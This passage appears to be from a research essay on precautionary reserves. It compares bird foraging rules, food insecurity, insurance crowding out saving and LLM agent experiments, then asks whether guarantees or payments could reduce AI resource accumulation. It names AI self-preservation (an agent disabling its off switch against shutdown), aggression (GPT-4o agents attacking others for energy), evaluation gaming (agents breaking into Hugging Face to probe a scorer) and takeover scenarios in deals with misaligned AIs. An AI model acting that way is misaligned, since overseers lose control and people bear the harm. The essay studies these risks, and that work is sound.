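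Higginson, Fawcett and Houston (2015), in *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation*, simulated how such a threshold might evolve if a more flexible rule uses more energy. Each simulated bird had 20 genes, each of which could set the threshold for a narrow range of food availability. Where a gene was inactive, the bird used the threshold from the nearest active gene below it. Food was plentiful in some generations and scarce in others, and the birds that lived longest had the most offspring. The simulation ran for a million generations of 2,000 birds.

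When flexibility required no extra energy, about 12 genes stayed active and the birds' thresholds were close to the best ones. When a full set of active genes would have raised a bird's energy use by 5 per cent, only about four remained. When it would have raised energy use by half, only one or two did. The remaining genes mostly covered conditions in which food was scarce, where a mistake is most dangerous. Birds with these smaller sets aimed for too much fat when food was plentiful, more than five times the best amount when flexibility required the most energy. Those with four genes also carried too little when food was scarcest. Birds with fewer genes still survived nearly as well as perfectly flexible birds, except in very hard conditions.

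Higginson's birds are bounded in their planning, since they always know how much food there is but cannot respond to it precisely. This limit made them hold larger reserves in good times and smaller ones in bad times. Only the result for good times supports the claim that bounded agents seek more resources, and that is when the extra fat was least useful.

People may also have inherited a rule that suits other conditions. Nettle and colleagues combined 125 studies of food insecurity and body weight, most of them from rich countries. People with insecure access to food had about 21 per cent higher odds of having a high body weight. Adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the effect by about a third.

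The association came almost entirely from women in rich countries, for whom the odds were about 50 per cent higher. There was no association in men or, on average, in poorer countries. Nettle and his co-authors suggest that food-insecure people in poorer countries may want a larger reserve but cannot build one because the available food contains too little energy. In Trinidad and Tobago, for example, people with insecure access to food were no heavier than others, but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight.

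Their explanation for men is less convincing. In the model, animals respond less to insecurity if extra weight is a greater disadvantage to them, which might have been true of men who hunted and fought. But a disadvantage that large would make men extremely lean, and they are not. The human studies are also mostly surveys, so they cannot establish cause as the bird experiments can. Nettle and his co-authors conclude that food insecurity is at most one of several causes of obesity.

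Plentiful food alone does not explain obesity either, since the obesity rate in 2014 was 33.7 per cent in the United States and 3.3 per cent in Japan. Nettle and his co-authors think that insecurity and energy-rich food act together. A tendency to eat more when food might run out would have given our ancestors only a modest layer of fat, because their food was not rich enough for more. The same tendency can make someone obese if they have an unreliable income and live near a supermarket.

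If an animal inherits the rule that sets its reserve, the size of that reserve therefore depends on past conditions as well as present danger. An AI agent's reserve would similarly depend on the conditions it was trained in.

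## Do present AI agents hold reserves when they are uncertain?

Researchers have put language models into simulated economies, games of chance and contests for food. None of the experiments described here measured an agent's own reserve while varying how uncertain its future was, so they provide no direct evidence for the claim about bounded agents. Some agents did leave money unspent, but the experiments don't show that they did so as a precaution.

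### When running out ends the run

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent that must stop as soon as its resources are gone. They adapt the survival bandit, a problem about a gambler who chooses between slot machines until her time or money runs out. An agent with budget $b$ chooses an action $a$ and receives a reward $R_a$, which can be negative. Its budget becomes $b' = b + \max(-b, R_a)$, so it never falls below zero. The value of having budget $b$ at step $t$ is

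$$v_t(b) = \max_a E\big[\max(-b, R_a) + v_{t+1}(b')\big],$$

and a budget of zero is worth nothing. The first term encourages risk, because the agent can lose no more than it has, however bad the outcome. The second encourages caution, because an agent that goes broke earns nothing later.

In one example, an AI assistant's budget is its user's patience, and the user leaves when it runs out. The table shows what each kind of answer is worth on average when the budget is 10 and one round remains.

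| Answer | Possible rewards | Worth to the user | Worth to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user, who bears the whole loss if things go wrong. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, since the assistant would still lose only 10. Its designers could add more than 8 to the reward for a neutral response, but the assistant would then ask for more detail, which is worth only 1 to the user. Rewarding satisfied users would not single out the moderate answer, because both answers can satisfy the user.

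With many rounds left, the same small budget makes the assistant cautious. If it asks for more detail, it needs 11 rounds to raise its budget from 10 to 21, enough to survive one dissatisfied response. Two very detailed answers would raise it to 30, but about one time in ten the user would leave first. That risk is worth taking only if the rest of the conversation is short. In the calculations, the assistant stopped choosing the risky answer when the number of rounds rose from 100 to 200.

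An assistant with a large enough budget chooses the answer with the highest average reward. The worst loss in a round is 100, so a budget of more than 100 for each remaining round is always enough. The reserve it needs is therefore finite and shrinks as fewer rounds remain.

The switch between caution and risk resembles the energy-budget rule for hungry birds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that an agent may have to plan over a short horizon because it lacks the computation for a longer one. Such an agent behaves as if the end were near, so with a small budget it gambles when it should be building a reserve. Their theorems otherwise assume an agent that knows all the probabilities and calculates perfectly.

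### Two coins

The researchers also gave a small version of the problem to five language models. A player starts with 1 dollar and chooses a coin each round. The silver coin always pays 1 dollar. The golden coin wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability, and the game stops if the player runs out of money.

If there are three rounds and the player never has to pay a debt, starting with gold leaves the player with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds, silver is better, at $11 compared with $10 for gold. Three models that reason at length before answering (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one when the instructions let them think as long as they needed. Two models without such reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both. When the researchers told the three reasoning models to answer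 quickly, they all chose silver in the short game too.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues see the quick answers as a sign that limited computation makes a model risk-averse. But the silver coin also has the higher average payoff on a single flip, 1 dollar against 0, so a model that compared only the averages would choose it without any caution. A better test would give the golden coin the higher average payoff and make silver the choice that keeps the player in the game.

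The transcripts give further reasons for doubt. Under the instructions, a losing player must "pay up" 10 dollars, with no mention of the debt being forgiven. A player who would owe the missing 9 dollars should choose silver, so GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash may have read the rules that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the limit on losses in the short game but left it out in the long one, where it valued starting with gold at 4.5 dollars instead of 9 and reached the right choice by a wrong calculation. The researchers say they did not mean these trials as statistical evidence. The trials also concern which risks a model takes, not how much it keeps in reserve.

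### A grant that stays in the bank

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where 100 agents work, shop and run businesses. The researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each and followed them for 13 simulated days. They repeated the experiment nine times, and all the agents used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B.

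At the end, the lucky agents still held 96.7 per cent of the grant. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the others, which could be due to chance. Regmi and colleagues compare this with people, who typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. This exaggerates the difference, because the figures for people usually cover three months or longer.

The agents hardly needed the grant as a reserve. In ordinary runs, the median agent had about 24,000 rupees, and agents without a grant spent about 1,900 in 13 days, so a typical agent could have kept spending at that rate for more than five months without income. It had not saved most of this money, since its wealth after two weeks depended almost entirely on its starting wealth.

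Inertia explains the unspent money at least as well as precaution does. Agents who owned businesses could change their prices, but did so only about 18 times in a run with some 28,000 actions. Agents kept inviting each other to talk although 97 per cent of the invitations failed, mostly because of a conversation limit described in the error message. If agents had learned from bad days how much to keep, removing their memory tools should have affected their wealth, but it had no detectable effect. But that comparison used only six pairs of runs, so it could have missed a modest effect.

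Replacing Qwen with another model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered median wealth by 23 per cent. gpt-oss-20b also failed more than twice as often when it tried to work or trade, so we cannot tell whether it was aiming for a smaller reserve or was just worse at earning. Regmi and colleagues did not vary how risky the agents' incomes were, which a test of precaution would require.

### Advice to save, but not to spend

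Uncertainty did matter in *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a study of the advice a model gives people. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 in which each person asked GPT-5.2 for advice every year and followed it exactly.

Nearly everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. The researchers assigned the requests at random among people in similar circumstances, so they could see which topics changed the advice. Requests that mentioned economic conditions, usually worries about inflation or a recession, raised the recommended saving rate by about 4 percentage points. The theory of precautionary saving predicts such an increase.

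GPT-5.2 gave much less sensible advice about using the reserve. When people lost their jobs and about half their income, it advised them to cut their spending by a similar proportion, even though they had enough savings to avoid this. In the economists' model, spending barely falls after a job loss. More than 98 per cent of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended in retirement were at or below 4 per cent of a person's savings, a popular rule of thumb that leaves most people with more than they need.

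To fit this advice to a standard model of saving, Choukhmane and colleagues had to assume a $\beta$ of 1.034, meaning that people value next year's consumption more than this year's. In the earlier example of a worker who may lose her income permanently, the target reserve grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 1. When the researchers wrote a more detailed request, the estimate fell to 0.99 and the advice produced steadier spending. The advice may also be deliberately strict, since people often save less than they are told to.

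An agent that managed its own budget in the same way would build up a reserve and then be reluctant to draw on it. But GPT-5.2 was advising people, and much of what people write about money recommends an emergency fund. Its advice mentioned ready cash or emergency savings 84 per cent of the time, though only 6 per cent of the requests did. An agent might not apply this advice to its own computing budget.

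### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they use energy at every step and die when it runs out. Moving uses 2 units, staying still uses 1, and finding a source of energy gives 50. The agents receive these rules but no instruction to survive.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini agents could reproduce by using 150 units of energy. Most did so soon after they had enough, which left them with almost none, while a minority first built up much more. Energy was plentiful and few agents died, so a small reserve was reasonable. The experiment did not test whether agents waited longer when energy was scarce or hard to predict.

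Models also differed in whether they stopped gathering. In a world with two rich patches of energy, agents using GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while those using GPT-4o continued.

An agent's stated plans for reserves can differ from its actions. In a sample response that Masumori and Ikegami print, an agent with 343 units of energy plans to prioritise "systematic energy accumulation" and then stays where it is. The nearest sources are two moves away, and by staying it passes up a gain of 46 units.

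In trials where two agents had 20 units of energy each and no more to find, GPT-4o attacked the other agent to take its energy in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. The other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent.

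All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times without the extra sentence and once with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 12. These agents also faced certain starvation, not an uncertain future, so their attacks provide little evidence about precaution.

### Knowing what a task will need

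An agent must estimate how much it will use in order to hold a sensible reserve. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents, at each step of a task, to give upper and lower limits on what they still needed and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four environments, the agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at these estimates, with a correlation of about 0.35. Even a skilled agent could therefore hold too small a reserve, like the earlier agent that overrated its chance of success and bought too little fuel.

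Language models also have trouble keeping to a budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes research in which models often exceeded tight limits on how much text they could produce while reasoning. It also reports that giving agents more tool calls, such as web searches, did not by itself improve their performance. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes showing an agent, before every step, how much of its budget it has used and how much remains.

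### A test that would separate the motives

An agent can gather resources or access for reasons other than precaution. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Some simulations cannot show whether an agent saves as a precaution, because their scoring also rewards wealth. In *EcoGym* (2026), an agent working as a freelancer fails if it runs out of money or energy, which gives it a reason to keep a reserve. But its score also rises with the money it has at the end, so an agent that ignored every risk would still save. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) avoids this problem in a model of households by setting the return on savings so low that a rational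 household saves only to prepare for changes in its income.

A test for AI agents could do the same. Suppose an agent receives 10 credits in each of 50 rounds and can exchange each credit for one point. After the agent makes its exchanges in a round, there is a one-in-five chance of a fault. If a fault occurs, the agent loses 20 points unless it has 6 credits left for a repair. Unspent credits lose a tenth of their value each round and are worthless at the end, so the agent has no reason to accumulate them for the return.

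The researchers would vary only how predictable the faults were. As in the experiment in which starlings' food bowls turned green, one group would receive a warning at the start of every round with a fault, and the other would receive the same number of warnings at random. With accurate warnings, a perfect planner would keep 6 credits only when a fault was coming, or 1.2 per round on average. Without useful warnings, it would keep 6 in every round except the last, when it should spend everything because the 6 points gained would exceed the expected loss of 4. The table shows how one might interpret some possible results.

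| Average reserve with accurate warnings | Without useful warnings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | sensible precaution |
| 1.2 | 15 | precaution beyond what is useful |
| 15 | 15 | habit or inertia |
| 0 | 0 | failure to prepare for faults |

The test should include agents of different planning ability, measured separately on long scheduling tasks where everything is known in advance. Researchers could also give the same model more or less time to reason, as in the coin game. If limited planning makes agents seek more resources, weaker planners should add more to their reserves than stronger ones when the warnings become useless. If weaker planners instead hold too much in both groups, unpredictability isn't the cause.

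Each condition would need far more than six runs, and the test should use several versions of the instructions, since a single sentence may have changed GPT-4o's behaviour. It should also use current models, because those in the coin game and the starvation trials date from 2024 and 2025. A stronger planner might keep a reserve closer to the right size, or find reasons to gather credits that the designers had not considered.

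## Would a guaranteed backstop make AI agents accumulate less?

A household needs a smaller reserve against a bad year if someone else promises to cover the loss. Economists say that such a promise, or backstop, crowds out private saving. If AI agents gathered resources as a precaution, their developers might similarly reduce the accumulation by guaranteeing whatever the reserves were meant to secure.

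### How insurance replaces saving

The saver with logarithmic utility who earns 100 now and either 150 or 50 later puts aside 11.2. Suppose she can sign a contract that takes 25 from her in the good year and gives her 25 in the bad one. She will then earn either 125 or 75, and the best amount to save solves

$$\frac{1}{100-s} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{125+s} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{75+s},$$

which gives about 3.0. Halving the swing removes nearly three quarters of her saving, because precaution depends on the variance of her income, and half the swing means a quarter of the variance. A contract that moves the full 50, as in the earlier example, leaves her no reason to save.

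A free guarantee reduces saving more than a contract she has to pay for. If someone promises to raise her income to 75 in the bad year and asks for nothing in the good one, she saves nothing. She still faces some risk, but she expects to be richer later than she is now, which offsets her remaining wish to save as a precaution.

Governments often help only people who have little money of their own, a condition called an asset test. Suppose the guarantee raises her income in the bad year only from 50 to 52. If she gets the extra 2 whatever she has saved, she saves 10.3. If she gets it only when her income and savings together fall short of 52, she does best to save nothing. Saving 11.2 would give her 61.2 in the bad year but disqualify her from the guarantee, and the sacrifice is no longer quite worth making.

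*Precautionary Saving and Social Insurance* (Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes, 1995) uses this mechanism to explain why many Americans with low lifetime incomes hold so little wealth. In its simulations, asset-tested support discouraged these households from saving, and the model reproduced the observed pattern without assuming that poorer people are less patient. The simulations alone cannot establish that this support is the actual cause of low wealth.

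### What happened when governments insured people

Gruber and Yelowitz (1999), in *Public Health Insurance and Private Savings*, looked for the effect in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Between 1984 and 1993, states extended it to more children and pregnant women, at different times and up to different ages. Similar families could therefore have very different amounts of cover depending on where they lived and how old their children were. Gruber and Yelowitz predicted each family's cover from the state, the year, the children's ages and the parents' education, so that the family's own decisions about work and saving would not distort the comparison.

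By one estimate, Medicaid lowered the wealth of eligible households by 16.3 per cent in 1993 and raised their everyday spending by 4.2 per cent. For every 1,000 dollars of expected medical costs covered by the programme, wealth fell by 1.8 per cent in states without an asset test and by 4.4 per cent in states with one. Total wealth across all surveyed households fell by only about 1.3 per cent, because eligible households owned little to begin with.

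Later work makes the size of the effect less certain. Gittleman, in *Medicaid and Wealth*, applied the same method to a different survey and found that the results depended on how he predicted eligibility. *Public insurance and private savings* found the effect concentrated among households with moderate wealth. It was small among the wealthiest households and among the poorest, who have few savings to give up.

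Engen and Gruber (2001), in *Unemployment Insurance and Precautionary Saving*, compared American workers' savings with the benefits they would receive if they lost their jobs. Where benefits replaced an extra 10 percentage points of lost wages, workers held between 1.4 and 5.6 per cent less in financial assets. The effect was stronger among workers with a higher risk of unemployment, as expected if the savings are a precaution.

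The Taiwanese evidence is the most useful for separating precaution from the effect of asset tests, because Taiwan's National Health Insurance has no asset test. Before it began in March 1995, government employees could insure their whole families, but most other workers could insure only themselves. *National Health Insurance and precautionary saving* (Chou, Liu and Hammitt, 2003) compared the two groups before and after the change in a sample of 65,953 households. Relative to government families, saving fell by 13.7 per cent in households where the head worked in the private sector and the spouse had no job, and by 8.6 per cent where both worked in the private sector. Saving fell most among households that saved least, which fits the theory that prudence weakens as people get richer.

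Chou and colleagues checked their method on couples with one spouse in each sector, who already had family cover and so had no reason to change their saving. Their saving still fell by an estimated 5 per cent. That could be due to chance, but it is more than half the size of the smaller effect, so something other than insurance may have contributed. The sample also left out households that spent more than they earned. Kuan and Chen (2013), in *Effects of National Health Insurance on precautionary saving*, put these at about 18.9 per cent of the total. If insurance led some families to start spending more than they earned, the estimates are too small.

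In all these studies, people kept most of their savings. One reason is that households also save for retirement, a house or their children, which health insurance doesn't cover.

### Insured people who save more

Starr-McCluer (1996), in *Health Insurance and Precautionary Savings*, found that working-age American households with private health insurance had significantly more wealth than comparable households without it, the opposite of what we would expect if insurance crowded out saving. *Private Medical Insurance and Saving* (2003) reports a similar pattern in Britain, although private cover there only supplements a public health service.

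Comparing people with and without private insurance can mislead, because people choose whether to buy it. Suppose cautious people buy insurance and save 20, but would save 30 without it, while carefree people buy none and save 5. In a survey, insured people would save 15 more, although insurance lowered their saving by 10. Gruber and Yelowitz, and Chou and colleagues, therefore studied changes that governments made. Starr-McCluer tried to correct for selection and still found a positive effect of insurance on saving, so selection may not be the whole explanation.

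Hsu (2011), in *Health Insurance and Precautionary Saving*, shows that insured people can save more than uninsured people even if everyone saves as a precaution. In his model of the American economy, asset-tested public support discourages uninsured people from saving. Insured people mostly get their coverage from an employer, and they save while they have it because they could lose it with their job. If he is right, a backstop that the guarantor can withdraw reduces saving less than a permanent one.

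### Guarantees for AI agents

The simplest backstop for an AI agent would be an assured budget. In the proposed test with credits and faults, a careful agent would have no reason to keep 6 credits for a repair if its operator promised to pay for repairs. The operator could also copy the asset test by paying only when the agent's own holdings ran out, which should shrink its reserve further. But the operator would then have to see everything the agent held, and the agent would gain by hiding some of it. Gruber and Yelowitz point out that families with large savings may treat an asset-tested programme as irrelevant, and an agent that had already accumulated a lot might do the same.

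A guarantee could also cover interruptions. The earlier agent plans for the worst case, a 0.5 chance of shutdown, and gives up 15 of the 100 its work is worth to disable its off switch. Suppose its developers guaranteed to restore it after any pause, and it valued its work after restoration at 90. In the worst case, leaving the switch alone would then be worth 95, compared with 85 for disabling it. Leaving the switch alone would be at least as good as disabling it as long as the agent valued the restored work at 70 or more. However, the guarantee would matter little to the machine that wants its button pressed at every moment, since nobody would press the button during the pause.

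These guarantees remove only the precautionary motive for accumulating resources. An agent that wants resources for the returns they bring may even accumulate faster with a backstop, because it no longer needs to hold a reserve. Suppose an agent has 100 units, keeps 20 in reserve and invests the other 80 at 10 per cent a year. After ten years it has about 227. With a guarantee it can invest all 100, and it ends up with about 259.

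### Paying an AI to cooperate

Some writers on AI safety propose paying AI systems with goals different from ours to behave well. The payment gives a system something to lose. It isn't insurance, but a dependable income also reduces the need for a reserve.

Redwood Research proposes a deal for early misaligned systems in which the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes it knew about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless, such as computing time to work out what it values.

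Redwood Research argues that promising an AI resources in return for its help could suit even an AI that always wants more. For example, suppose an early system has a 0.5 per cent chance of gaining control of everything, and people have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control over later systems, or 90 per cent with its help. They promise it 2 per cent of all future resources if it helps and they succeed. The deal raises the AI's expected share from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, and people's from 80 to about 88 per cent.

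The AI would accept a much smaller offer if it valued each extra unit of resources less than the last. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training systems to have this attitude whatever their other goals turn out to be. Without it, an AI with an even chance of seizing the universe would accept nothing less than half of it. People would be reluctant to give up that much, and the AI might not believe the offer.

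As an ideal, Thornley and MacAskill recommend the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and $\alpha$ measures its aversion to risk. Utility never rises above 1, so even the universe is worth at most 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chance of a successful rebellion is 50 per cent, rebelling is worth 0.5. An offer of $x$ dollars that the AI thinks people will honour with a chance of 51 per cent is worth $0.51(1-e^{-0.01x})$, which exceeds 0.5 once $x$ is about 394. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. With a much smaller $\alpha$ of 0.000001, the AI would want about 3.94 million dollars, or roughly 1,000 dollars a day, which could still be a bargain for the work of a very capable system.

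The sum is enough only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it put the chance of payment at 49 per cent, no amount would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill therefore do not expect the scheme to restrain AIs that are almost certain to win. They look to earlier, weaker AIs for help in preparing for those. They also warn against making AIs too risk-averse, since an extremely cautious AI would rather steal 10 dollars with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

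This utility function is exponential, so an AI's precautionary saving does not shrink as it gets richer. An AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.01, facing the same swing of 50 in its later income, would save 6.0 whatever its wealth. The training that makes rebellion unattractive would therefore give an AI a lasting reason to hold reserves, which an AI with a linear goal would not have. A believable guarantee of its income would remove that reason, so the two proposals work better together.

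Critics of the proposal worry that a risk-averse AI would delay a takeover attempt until success was nearly certain. Paying for work also gets only as much quality as people can measure, which is a serious problem for safety research, where good work is hard to recognise. Anyone else with money could bribe the AI too. Another objection is that early, failed takeover attempts would be useful warnings. A reply in the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs* is that people might never hear of such an attempt, and would probably explain it away as one company's mistake if they did.

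### Would the agent believe the promise?

A guarantee reduces saving only to the extent that the saver trusts it. In the earlier example, the guarantor promises to raise the saver's income to 75 in the bad year. If she is certain that the guarantor will pay, she saves nothing. If she thinks the chance is 90 per cent, she saves 1.5, and at 50 per cent she saves 6.5, more than half of what she would save with no promise.

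An AI system has particular reasons to doubt a promised backstop. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have great control over what such a system perceives and remembers, so it cannot easily check whether an offer is real. The system may also know that researchers sometimes train false facts into models. By default, it forgets a negotiation when the conversation ends, and it cannot sue a company that breaks its word because it is not a legal person.

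The foundation in Redwood Research's plan is meant to make the offer more credible, because the AI would rely more on the foundation's trustees than on the company. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from Forethought, is a company policy drafted for the same purpose. A larger offer can make up for some doubt, but Redwood Research notes that an implausibly large one is harder to believe. This favours Thornley and MacAskill's small payments, which a company could make repeatedly to build a record of keeping its promises.

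*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding much of the problem with deals that both sides can soon complete and verify. This works for a payment in exchange for information. A backstop is harder to fit into a short deal because it is meant to pay out in a future emergency. The guarantor could still earn trust by promptly covering small losses before the agent had to rely on it for a large one.

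### Recklessness

Insurance can make people careless because someone else bears part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose an agent can try a project that gains 30 or loses 40 with equal chance. The project loses 5 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average declines. If a guarantor covers any loss above 10, the agent gains 10 on average and goes ahead, while the guarantor pays 15 on average. The agent would decline only if it had to bear more than 30 of the loss.

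A guarantor can limit this by covering only events that the agent does not control, such as a pause ordered by the developer or a rise in the price of computing time. In other cases, it is often unclear whether the agent was in control. When an agent runs out of money halfway through a task, its operator may not be able to tell whether the task was unexpectedly hard or the agent wasted its budget.

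Paying AIs to confess can go wrong in a similar way. Redwood Research expects that models trained on texts about deals might sometimes claim to be misaligned and offer a deal when they have nothing to reveal. It would probably make payment depend on whether the AI was scheming and able to help, though it might also pay some others to set a good precedent.

### Needs that the agent does not foresee

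An agent with a limited ability to predict may not know which risks to insure against. Suppose each of five kinds of fault has a 4 per cent chance of costing an agent 25 in the next month. A guarantee that covers all five saves the agent 5 on average, but an agent that has thought of only three would value it at 3. An overconfident agent that foresees no faults would value the guarantee at nothing, but it would also hold no reserve against faults for the guarantee to replace.

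An agent that suspects its list of possible faults is incomplete may care less about cover for any particular fault than about a promise to cover whatever goes wrong. A guarantor will be reluctant to make that promise, since the broadest cover is also the easiest to abuse. With only narrow cover, the agent still needs its own money for everything else. Medicaid pays only medical bills, for example, so a family still needs savings for a broken car. A narrow backstop may therefore reduce reserves least for an agent that knows it predicts poorly, even though that agent has the most reason to want protection.

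Limited planning can also stop a guarantee from reducing accumulation. An agent that follows the rule "always keep the barn full" will keep it full even after someone promises it grain, because it never worked out what the grain was for. The test with credits and faults could detect this if researchers added a group of agents whose repairs the operator always paid for. If these agents kept 6 credits at first but spent them after several paid repairs, they had probably distrusted the promise at first. If they still kept 6 after dozens of paid repairs, habit would be the more likely reason, and changing the rule would help more than improving the guarantee.
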